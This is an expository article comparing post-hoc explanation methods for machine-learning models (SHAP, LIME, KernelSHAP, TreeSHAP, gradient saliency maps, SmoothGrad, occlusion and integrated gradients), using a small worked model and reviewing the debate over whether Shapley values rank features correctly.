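# Comparing post-hoc explanation methods: SHAP, saliency maps, counterfactuals and activation maximisation

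## What the four kinds of explanation are and which properties they are compared on

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, produced after training and without changing the model. Such explanations are in demand because some models, above all deep neural networks, predict accurately but use too many parameters for a person to follow their calculations. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, date the field's rapid growth to about 2015, although statisticians had been fitting interpretable linear models since the start of the nineteenth century. The four dominant families of method are feature attribution, whose best-known members are SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations); saliency maps; counterfactual and adversarial samples; and activation maximisation.

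### Scores, gradients and baselines

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph, or "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel or the applicant's income and debts. The classifier computes a number for each class, called the class score or logit. It then converts the scores into probabilities, usually by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Explanations often target the score rather than the probability, since the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" fell.

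A model small enough to check by hand makes these terms concrete, and the same model recurs with each method below. It takes three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1, and computes one score:

s = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂

The model assigns an input to class C when s is above 2.5. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where s = 2 + 3 = 5. The feature x₃ does not appear in the formula, so changing it does not affect the score. The product 3x₁x₂ adds three points to the score, but would add nothing if either x₁ or x₂ were zero, and the formula does not determine how to divide the credit for those points between the two features.

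One recognised way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model whose reasoning can be read directly, then compare the explanation with that reasoning. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) calls this the white box check. Failing it is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is weaker evidence in the method's favour, because a formula with three features has none of the noise of a network trained on real data.

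The gradient of a score has one entry per feature, which gives the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the example, the entry for x₃ is zero everywhere. A gradient describes how the score changes only near one input, so it can be a poor guide to what would happen if a feature were removed entirely.

A feature's contribution is measured relative to a baseline, the reference input or distribution of inputs that stands for the feature being absent. In the example, the baseline is (0, 0, 0), where s = 0. Real data seldom have such an obvious baseline. *Beyond Faithfulness* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that looks for fractures in X-ray images. Integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients on the way from a baseline to the input, commonly uses an all-black baseline. A fracture often shows up as a black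 line, so its pixels equal the baseline and the method marks them as unimportant. Using a distribution avoids relying on a single reference point. EXPLAIN, a method described in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018), hides a feature by substituting each of its possible values in turn and averaging the model's predictions, weighted by how common each value is.

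### Post-hoc or built-in, local or global, model-agnostic or model-specific

Some models, such as a short decision tree, need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls this transparency and contrasts it with post-hoc explanation, which may convey something useful without making the mechanism clear. He doubts that linear models and trees are inherently transparent, since a linear model with thousands of engineered features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Post-hoc explanation has the advantage of leaving the model unchanged, so predictive accuracy does not fall. Lipton warns, however, that people may end up optimising for plausible but misleading explanations.

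A local explanation covers a model's output for one input, while a global explanation covers its behaviour over all inputs or a whole class. The two overlap because researchers can combine many local explanations into a global one. Robnik-Šikonja describes model explanations as usually being sums of local explanations over many training instances.

A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, because it works by perturbing the input and measuring how the output changes. A model-specific method also needs internal information, such as gradients or the activations of a particular layer. Boggust and colleagues give the example of an analyst who wants to compare an image network with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. LIME can explain both, but GradCAM can't explain the forest because it uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer, which a forest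 doesn't have.

### The four questions

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that shows which features a score came from. A saliency map is a feature attribution over the pixels or regions of an image, drawn as a heatmap to show which parts of the image the score is sensitive to. Boggust and colleagues use the term more broadly and count SHAP and LIME among "saliency methods", but the narrower, image-only sense keeps these two uses separate.

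A counterfactual sample is a changed version of an input, as close to the original as possible, that the model classifies differently. It shows what would have to change for the decision to change. The true class may change too, since an applicant with a higher income, for example, may really be a better risk. An adversarial sample is also a slightly changed input, but its true class stays the same and the model classifies it wrongly, as can happen when imperceptible noise is added to a photograph of a dog.

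Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes a chosen unit or class score as large as possible. It can start from random noise, whereas attributions, saliency maps and counterfactual samples all start from a particular case. The resulting input may be far from the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic inputs lie.

Nauta and colleagues sort explanations by the format of their output. Their categories include feature importance, heatmaps and "representation synthesis", which covers activation maximisation. Counterfactuals have no separate category because, they reason, a counterfactual answers a different type of question but takes the form of one of the other categories. That is sensible for a survey of formats, but it hides the difference in the questions explanations answer, which matters most when choosing a method.

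### Where the lists of desirable properties come from

Classifiers are comparatively easy to judge because their predictions can be compared with the correct labels. The book chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* points out that explanations of real models have no known correct answers to compare them with. Researchers have instead drawn up lists of properties that a good explanation should have.

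Lipton wrote before most of the lists appeared, largely to complain that papers claimed interpretability for their models without saying what it was. He found that people wanted interpretability for quite different purposes, including trust, causal insight, transfer to new situations, useful information and fair decisions. He traced the demand to a mismatch between what a model optimises and what its users care about. In one of his examples, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The association was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Lipton concluded that any claim about interpretability should be based on a specific definition, and that a paper offering post-hoc explanations should state its objective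 and give evidence of meeting it.

*Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, 2018) separates properties of explanation methods from properties of individual explanations. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* relays the list. The properties of a method are its expressive power (the kind of statement it can produce), translucency (how much it relies on the model's internals), portability (how many kinds of model it works with) and algorithmic complexity. An individual explanation has nine properties, including fidelity to the model, stability between similar inputs, comprehensibility, and representativeness (how many instances it covers). The same chapter describes comprehensibility as hard to define or measure, but very important to get right.

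Nauta and colleagues worked from a systematic search of twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They arrived at twelve properties, which they call the Co-12:

| Dimension | Properties |
|---|---|
| Content | correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity |
| Presentation | compactness, composition, confidence |
| User | context, coherence, controllability |

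Correctness means that the explanation is true to the model, and coherence means that it fits what people already believe. Nauta and colleagues insist on testing the two separately. A model trained on flawed data learns nonsensical relations, and a reader may blame a correct explanation for showing them. Actual evaluations fell well short of this advice. Of the 312 papers in their sample that introduced an explanation method, 33 per cent offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked right. User studies appeared in 22 per cent, and fewer than a quarter of those involved domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall. Among papers that measured anything, the largest group measured only one property, often coherence. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, still takes its evaluation criteria from the Co-12 list.

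*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers only properties that can be written as formulas, and finds that almost all of them fall into four groups. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Faithfulness is how well it captures the model's decision process. Complexity is the effort a person needs to understand it, which the formulas approximate with various measures of size. Homogeneity is whether another property, such as faithfulness, holds equally across subgroups; explanations that are accurate for men but inaccurate for women are not homogeneous.

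Even the properties on the shorter list have inconsistent names. Subhash and colleagues note that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability or even fidelity. Using one word for several quantities is worse for a reader trying to compare results. "Consistency" in the Co-12 means that identical inputs get identical explanations. In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* it means that different models with similar predictions get similar explanations, which the chapter describes as undesirable if the models reach those predictions through different features. "Sensitivity" is undesirable when a trivial change to the input alters the explanation, but desirable when scrambling the model's parameters does so.

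"Completeness" may be the most misleading of these words. Nauta and colleagues use it for the extent to which an explanation covers the model's behaviour. In the attribution work that Boggust and colleagues review, it means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores at the input and at the baseline. In the small model that difference is 5 − 0 = 5, so the attribution (0, 0, 5) is complete in this second sense, even though it assigns the whole difference to x₃, the only feature the model does not use.

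### Six properties for comparing the four families

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, whether or not the prediction is right. Robnik-Šikonja states that a correct explanation of a wrong prediction is possible.

Scope is the range of inputs for which an explanation holds. It may be a single input, a neighbourhood around it, a class or the whole input space.

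Class representation is what the model has learned to use as evidence for a class, across all the forms its members take. The methods are compared on how much of this their explanations can show. An explanation with wide scope may not show it. In the small model, for example, class C contains (1, 0.5, 0), which scores 3.5, (0.6, 1, 1), which scores 3, and (1, 1, 1). A ranking of the features by average importance would cover all these inputs but not show which combinations of values put an input in the class.

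Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, random seed or settings change in ways that should not matter. If a small change to the input flips the model's decision, that change does matter, and an explanation that stays the same has missed something.

An explanation is useful to people if it helps them do a task better, such as predicting the model's outputs, catching its errors or deciding what to do next. Testing this requires an experiment that compares how well people do the task with and without the explanation. Short explanations are easier to read, but size is only a proxy for usefulness.

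The comparison includes the access and computing time each method needs. Access means whether the method needs gradients as well as queries to the model, and whether it needs training data.

The older lists cover these six unevenly. A dash below means that the list has no close counterpart.

| Property | Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
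| Faithfulness | fidelity | correctness, completeness | faithfulness |
| Scope | representativeness | – | – |
| Class representation | – | – | – |
| Stability | stability | continuity, consistency | robustness |
| Usefulness to people | comprehensibility | compactness, context, coherence | complexity |
| Access and cost | translucency, portability, algorithmic complexity | – | – |

Some of the gaps are deliberate. Nauta and colleagues exclude running time because it does not directly affect the quality of an explanation, and they treat local and global as types of explanation. The empty row has more to do with what the field has studied. They found that most methods explain single predictions, and researchers who build a list of properties from evaluating those methods have little reason to include one about the class as a whole.

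The four families can be ranked overall only if one does at least as well as the others on every property, or if somebody decides how much each property counts. The first condition fails even for some pairs of methods. Boggust and colleagues rank SHAP above plain gradients on minimality, since it gives significant values to fewer features, but SHAP requires more computation. Some properties also conflict. Subhash and colleagues observe that when a model's output changes rapidly, a faithful explanation may have to change rapidly too, making it less stable.

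How much weight each property gets depends on the purpose of the explanation. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false positives, because acting on a feature that makes no difference wastes effort and leaves the loan refused. The scientist can rule out false positives with her own knowledge and will spend hours on a long list, but she needs it to include every real interaction. An explanation with forty entries, five of them spurious, could work well for the scientist and be nearly useless to the applicant.

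## The case for SHAP: dividing a prediction among its features

The product term in the small model must be divided among the features it multiplies, much as business partners who earn more together than they would separately must divide the extra. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for such cases in 1953. SHAP applies this rule to predictions, treating the features as the partners and the score as the profit.

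### Shapley's rule and its axioms

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which gives the amount each subset of players could earn on its own. Under Shapley's rule, the players join one at a time, and a player's share is the average rise in the total when that player joins, taken over all possible orders. For n players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

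The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S join before i.

For the input (1, 1, 1), let v(S) be the score when the features in S keep their values and the others are set to the baseline of zero. The score is 2 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 5 with both. Adding x₃ never changes the score, so x₃ gets 0 and only the order in which the other two are added matters.

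| Order of joining | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 2 | 3 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The attribution is therefore (3.5, 1.5, 0), which adds up to 5.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Efficiency means the shares add up to the total. Symmetry gives equal shares to players who add the same amount to every coalition, and the dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Additivity requires a player's share in two games combined to equal the sum of their shares in each.

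These axioms determine the small model's attributions without averaging over orders. Its score is the sum of 2x₁ and 3x₁x₂. In the game for 2x₁, the other features are dummies, so x₁ gets both points. In the game for 3x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable and get 1.5 points each. Additivity then gives (3.5, 1.5, 0). *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative rule that drops additivity and divides the total equally among all features that are not dummies, which would give (2.5, 2.5, 0).

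SHAP splits the interaction's three points equally between x₁ and x₂, and the attribution doesn't show that they came from an interaction. A model with no interaction, 3.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, would receive the same attribution for this input, even though setting x₁ to zero would reduce its score to 1.5 and the small model's score to 0. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) discusses Shapley residuals, extra quantities that can recover interactions of this kind.

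### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models need a value for every feature, so they cannot score half an input. Anyone who wants Shapley values for a prediction must first decide what v(S) is when some features are missing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, defined it as the model's expected output given the features in S. Three rules are in use:

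- The fixed-baseline rule gives each absent feature a set value, such as the zeros above.
- The marginal rule, also called interventional, draws the absent features from the data without regard to the values of the present ones, and averages the resulting scores.
- The conditional rule, also called observational, averages only over cases that match the present features.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional rule. Because conditional expectations are hard to estimate, they approximate them by assuming that the features are independent, which turns the conditional rule into the marginal one. If the model is also linear, replacing each absent feature with its average gives the same result.

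The marginal and conditional rules can give different attributions when features are correlated. Suppose that in the data x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₃ always equals x₂. The average score is then 1.75, and the attributions for (1, 1, 1) are as follows.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of zeros | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Marginal | 2.125 | 1.125 | 0 | 3.25 |
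| Conditional | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.25 |

The conditional rule gives half a point to x₃, even though the model never uses it, because learning that x₃ is 1 also reveals that x₂ is 1, which raises the expected score from 1.75 to 2.5.

Defenders of the marginal rule regard this as a plain error. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the marginal rule guarantees a value of zero to a feature that cannot change the prediction, and that the SHAP software uses this rule by default. Opponents of the marginal rule reply that it relies on impossible inputs. In the example, it uses the model's scores for cases where x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 0, which never occur. This is harmless when the model ignores x₃, but a model that uses both features has learned little about such cases, so its scores for them may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack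 and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

The conditional rule has its own difficulty because adding a redundant feature can change the other features' values, a result Kumar and colleagues derive in general form. If the analyst leaves out x₃, the conditional values for x₁ and x₂ are 2.125 and 1.125. Including this redundant copy raises the value for x₁ to 2.25 and leaves x₂ and x₃ with a combined value of only 1. Two auditors who listed different features could therefore report different results for the same model.

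In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues answered that each rule suits a different purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the attribution should be true to the model. It should be true to the data for a biologist who wants to know which genes affect a drug response, because the biologist uses the model only to learn about the data.

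They tested both halves of this claim. Using records from the lending site LendingClub, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked using the marginal rule. For the biological case, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional rule recovered more of the 40 genes. Part of that advantage came from the choice of model, because even the marginal rule reflected the correlations better with an elastic net, which itself spreads weight across correlated genes.

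### LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, reaches an attribution by fitting a simple model around one input. It creates many altered copies of the input, for instance by removing words from a text or replacing patches of an image with the average of their neighbours. It records the original model's output for each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the input, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one. In Lundberg and Lee's notation, the fit minimises

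L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the squared error between the original model f and the simple model g, π is the weight given to each copy, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

If LIME's altered copies vary a numerical feature instead of removing it, the feature's coefficient is a slope. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) converts a slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's distance from a reference value. For copies very close to (1, 1, 1), the slopes in the small model are about 5, 3 and 0. With zero as the reference, the contributions add up to 8, though the score is 5. The two nonzero slopes each include the whole three-point interaction, so LIME counts it twice, whereas SHAP splits it between the two features.

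Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's linear model has the same form as a Shapley attribution, a constant plus one number per feature that is present. LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and they generally do not produce Shapley values. A particular set of weights does. For a subset S of n features the weight is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full subsets, which forces the fit to match the baseline score and the actual score exactly. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Fitting the linear model with these weights and no complexity penalty is KernelSHAP. It is model-agnostic, and by estimating all the values together it needs fewer model evaluations than estimating each Shapley value separately.

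In the small model with a baseline of zeros, the six subsets between empty and full happen to have equal weights. The best fit is again (3.5, 1.5, 0). It matches the model exactly for {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} but is 1.5 points too high for each of the other four, an error equal to half the interaction.

TreeSHAP is a faster algorithm for decision trees and random forests. It doesn't need to sample artificial inputs, because a tree records how many training examples reached each leaf. For a given set of present features, the algorithm estimates the expected output by averaging over the leaves that remain possible, weighted by those counts. This follows the conditional rule, but Kumar and colleagues observe that it assigns zero to any feature the trees don't use, because they contain no information about it. A marginal version of TreeSHAP also exists. KernelSHAP computes marginal values, although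 it started from a conditional definition. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP can therefore give different values for the same model, even without sampling error.

### Additive, unique and applicable to any model

Lundberg and Lee base their case on a theorem. Six existing methods, including LIME, explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature, and within this class "there is a unique solution" with three desirable properties. Local accuracy requires the constant and the numbers to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that a feature's number not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every subset of the other features. The unique solution is the Shapley values, so any method in the class that produces different numbers must break local accuracy or consistency.

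Because SHAP values add up, a bank can account for the whole gap between an applicant's score and the average score. Consistency prevents the explanation from giving income less importance when a developer makes the model rely on it more. Lundberg and Lee write that KernelSHAP "can be used on any model, including deep models". It also works with any kind of data, provided someone can define what it means for a word, an image patch or a table column to be absent.

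The theorem still leaves a choice of value function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states explicitly that the solution is unique once the value function is fixed. The table of rules above contains three different sets of Shapley values for one input to one model, and each set satisfies the axioms for its own value function.

Recent experiments also give SHAP some support. Selbæk and Hammer reasoned that a good explanation should contain enough information to rebuild the model's predictions. They turned each method's attributions into one curve per feature, added the curves and compared the total with the model's output on unseen data. Across 13 real datasets, whose features were mostly dependent on one another, SHAP did better than LIME and two methods that plot average effects. On synthetic data with independent features, one of those plotting methods did slightly better, as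 their theory predicted. A sum of one curve per feature cannot reproduce an interaction, so the test gives credit for the information SHAP keeps but provides little evidence about what it loses.

### What a reader can conclude from the numbers

Kumar and colleagues accept Shapley's theorem but dispute that its axioms suit explanation. They cite a game theory textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the other axioms. Additivity makes sense for a linear model, where a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. For other models, Shapley values can be uninformative.

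One of their examples is a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. If any feature is absent, the expected score is zero, so all the credit appears when the last feature is added. Every feature therefore gets an equal share, whatever its value. If two features are 10 and 0.1, the score is 1 and each gets 0.5.

A second example has only one feature, x, so x gets all the credit. The score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the score is 2 and the average score is 0, so x gets a value of 2. The score is already at its maximum there, so someone who took this large positive value as a reason to increase x would lower the score.

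Kumar and colleagues also question the comparison with the average score. Under the marginal and conditional rules, Shapley values explain why a score differs from the average, but there may be no case with that score. When x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, the small model gives scores of 0, 2 and 5, never the average of 1.75. People who ask why something happened usually have a more specific alternative in mind, such as the approval an applicant hoped for.

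Chen and colleagues offer a partial reply. Their loan experiment showed that marginal Shapley values can identify changes that lower a predicted risk. But the experiment used logistic regression, where the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, with no interactions or curves, so it did not test the kinds of model in Kumar and colleagues' examples. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved an impossibility theorem that extends doubts of this sort. A defender can also reasonably say that SHAP explains the present score and that advice on changing it requires a counterfactual. But that means giving up SHAP as a guide to action, except where the model is close to linear.

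### Relevant features with a value of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) sets out the basic failures: an irrelevant feature may get a non-zero value, a relevant one may get zero, and both may happen in the same prediction.

The definition of relevance used here comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member would end the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

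In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct a family of classifiers with two features. One of these classifiers has three classes, numbered 0, 3 and 4.

| x₁ | x₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), which belongs to class 3. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees class 3 whatever the value of x₂, so x₁ is relevant. The feature x₂ belongs to no minimal sufficient set. The smallest change that alters the class is to x₁ alone.

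If the four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 2.5. It is 3 when x₁ is known to be 1, 3.5 when x₂ is known to be 1, and 3 when both are known to be 1. x₁ adds 0.5 if it joins first and subtracts 0.5 if it joins after x₂, so its Shapley value is zero. x₂ adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins after x₁, so its value is 0.5. All the credit therefore goes to x₂, the irrelevant feature, and none to x₁, the only relevant one. Choosing between the marginal and conditional rules cannot help, because they agree when the features are independent, as they are here.

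If we recalculate with each baseline fixed, x₁ gets 1 against (0, 0) and −1 against (0, 1). It gets 0 against the other two baselines, which already have x₁ at 1. The average is zero because x₁ raises the output in one comparison and lowers it by the same amount in another.

SHAP can give a relevant feature a score of zero even in a regression model, whose output is a real quantity. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows this with several regression models, including one whose output varies continuously with the features. This counters one possible defence of SHAP, that class numbers are only labels and so averaging them is meaningless.

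A better defence is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. The feature x₂ affects the classifier because it decides between classes 0 and 4 whenever x₁ is 0. Shapley values compare the input with those cases, while relevance concerns only which features guarantee the current prediction. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that "irrelevant" has several legitimate definitions, including having no effect on the model anywhere and having no effect near a particular input. The feature x₂ is relevant under the first definition.

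Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this answer. They concede that a mismatch between two measures need not be a problem in itself, but maintain that a feature that plays no part in keeping or changing a prediction should get no importance for it. They are right that the Shapley values (0, 0.5) point to the wrong feature for someone who wants to know what would alter the decision. If the question is instead why the output is half a point above average, the values correctly divide that difference, but the division is not very helpful.

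### Corrected scores and the dispute since 2025

Critics have narrowed their diagnosis over time. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called any tool based on Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws solely to the value function, which leaves Shapley's formula intact. The proposed repair sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise, then applies the same formula. With this change, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0 in the two-feature classifier.

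The repair has a drawback, as the small model shows. Class C requires a score above 2.5. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees a score of only 2, and fixing x₂ at 1 guarantees nothing, but fixing both guarantees 5. The corrected scores are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0). They show that the decision needs both features, which (3.5, 1.5, 0) obscures. But they leave out the two points that x₁ contributes without x₂, and they no longer add up to the model's score.

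Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores, on eleven datasets. They measured how far the two programs agreed on the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on the Adult dataset and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, but this describes the digit results better than the iris results. The comparison cannot show which program is right, because it uses the disputed definition of relevance as its standard. For complex models, nuSHAP also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so a set of features that passes may fail on an input outside the sample.

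Other repairs keep the same general approach. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) uses the Banzhaf index, another measure of players' power in a game, alongside the Shapley value. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which comes from research on database queries, proposes a separate family of measures derived from the Shapley value that might avoid SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

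Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. The existing proofs don't establish how many findings would change. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading cases exist among Boolean functions with any number of variables, but doesn't establish how common such functions are. A 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, concludes more modestly from both sets of critics that the choice of value function substantially affects the attributions. Published SHAP values are therefore incomplete unless they are accompanied by the value function used.

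## The case for saliency maps: showing where in the input the score is sensitive

A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has about 150,000 input values, too many to read as a list of attributions. A saliency map shows the attributions as a heatmap, so a viewer can see whether the bright areas fall on, say, a dog or the lawn behind it. The meaning of a bright pixel depends on which quantity the method computes.

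### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its class score:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

Here w is the gradient of the class score at I₀, and a single backward pass through the network computes all its entries. Each pixel in a colour image has three entries, one per colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's brightness in their map. Where the map is bright, a small change to the corresponding input pixel would change the class score a lot.

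The absolute value does not show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that dropping the sign gave clearer saliency maps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One possible reason is that the sign depends on the background, since a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark one gives positive ones.

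Gradient maps tend to highlight the object. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 ImageNet competition and had an error rate of 46.4 per cent with five guesses per image. The winner's error rate was 29.9 per cent, but the Simonyan team's network had learned only from labels for whole images, without boxes. The team also had to extend the bright areas to similarly coloured pixels nearby, because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

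The maps are also speckled with bright pixels that seem unrelated to the object. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradient at one pixel through a series of images too similar for a person to tell apart, and found that it fluctuated sharply. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

A bright pixel now means that the score is sensitive to it on average across images close to this one. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye, using a random sample of 200 images. They also acknowledged that the speckle might be accurate, if scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. In that case smoothing would remove information.

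SmoothGrad can also introduce noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of the noisy copies contain values outside the valid pixel range, where the gradients are uninformative about real images. In the small model, features range from 0 to 1, so at the input (1, 1, 1) about half of the noisy values exceed the maximum.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient of the small model's score, 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, is (2 + 3x₂, 3x₁, 0), which equals (5, 3, 0) at (1, 1, 1). Several methods multiply each gradient entry by the feature's value to estimate that feature's contribution. In a linear model, this gives exactly what each feature adds to the score. In the small model, it gives (5, 3, 0) again. These contributions add up to 8, although the score is 5, because the method counts the interaction twice, as LIME does.

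Occlusion measures sensitivity without using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. An occlusion map highlights the areas that lower this probability when covered. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the network predicted "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball.

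In the small model, occlusion means setting one feature at a time to zero. This lowers the score by 5 for x₁ and by 3 for x₂, so occlusion gives (5, 3, 0), the same as the gradient. They agree here because the score changes at a constant rate as either feature goes from 1 to 0 while the other stays fixed.

The methods give different results at (1, 0, 1), where the score is 2. The table also includes integrated gradients, whose formula follows.

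| Method | At (1, 1, 1), score 5 | At (1, 0, 1), score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5, 3, 0) | (2, 3, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, on average | (5, 3, 0) | (2, 3, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (5, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Occlusion with zeros | (5, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | (3.5, 1.5, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |

The score at (1, 0, 1) is most sensitive to x₂, since a small increase in x₂ would raise it by three times that amount. But x₂ is zero and contributes nothing to the current score. A gradient map shows sensitivity rather than evidence, so it can be bright in a part of the image that currently provides no evidence for the class.

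### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that accounts for the whole score. This happens when the score has levelled off, which is known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though reducing x to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0. Similarly, when a network already assigns a probability near 1 to "fireboat", the gradient may be small for the features that led to that prediction.

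Integrated gradients, their solution, follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. It multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. In the small model, the slopes for the first two inputs at a fraction α of the way from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) are 2 + 3α and 3α. They average 3.5 and 1.5, so the attribution is (3.5, 1.5, 0), which adds up to 5. In an image, the method attributes a large part of the difference between the image's score and the baseline's to each bright pixel.

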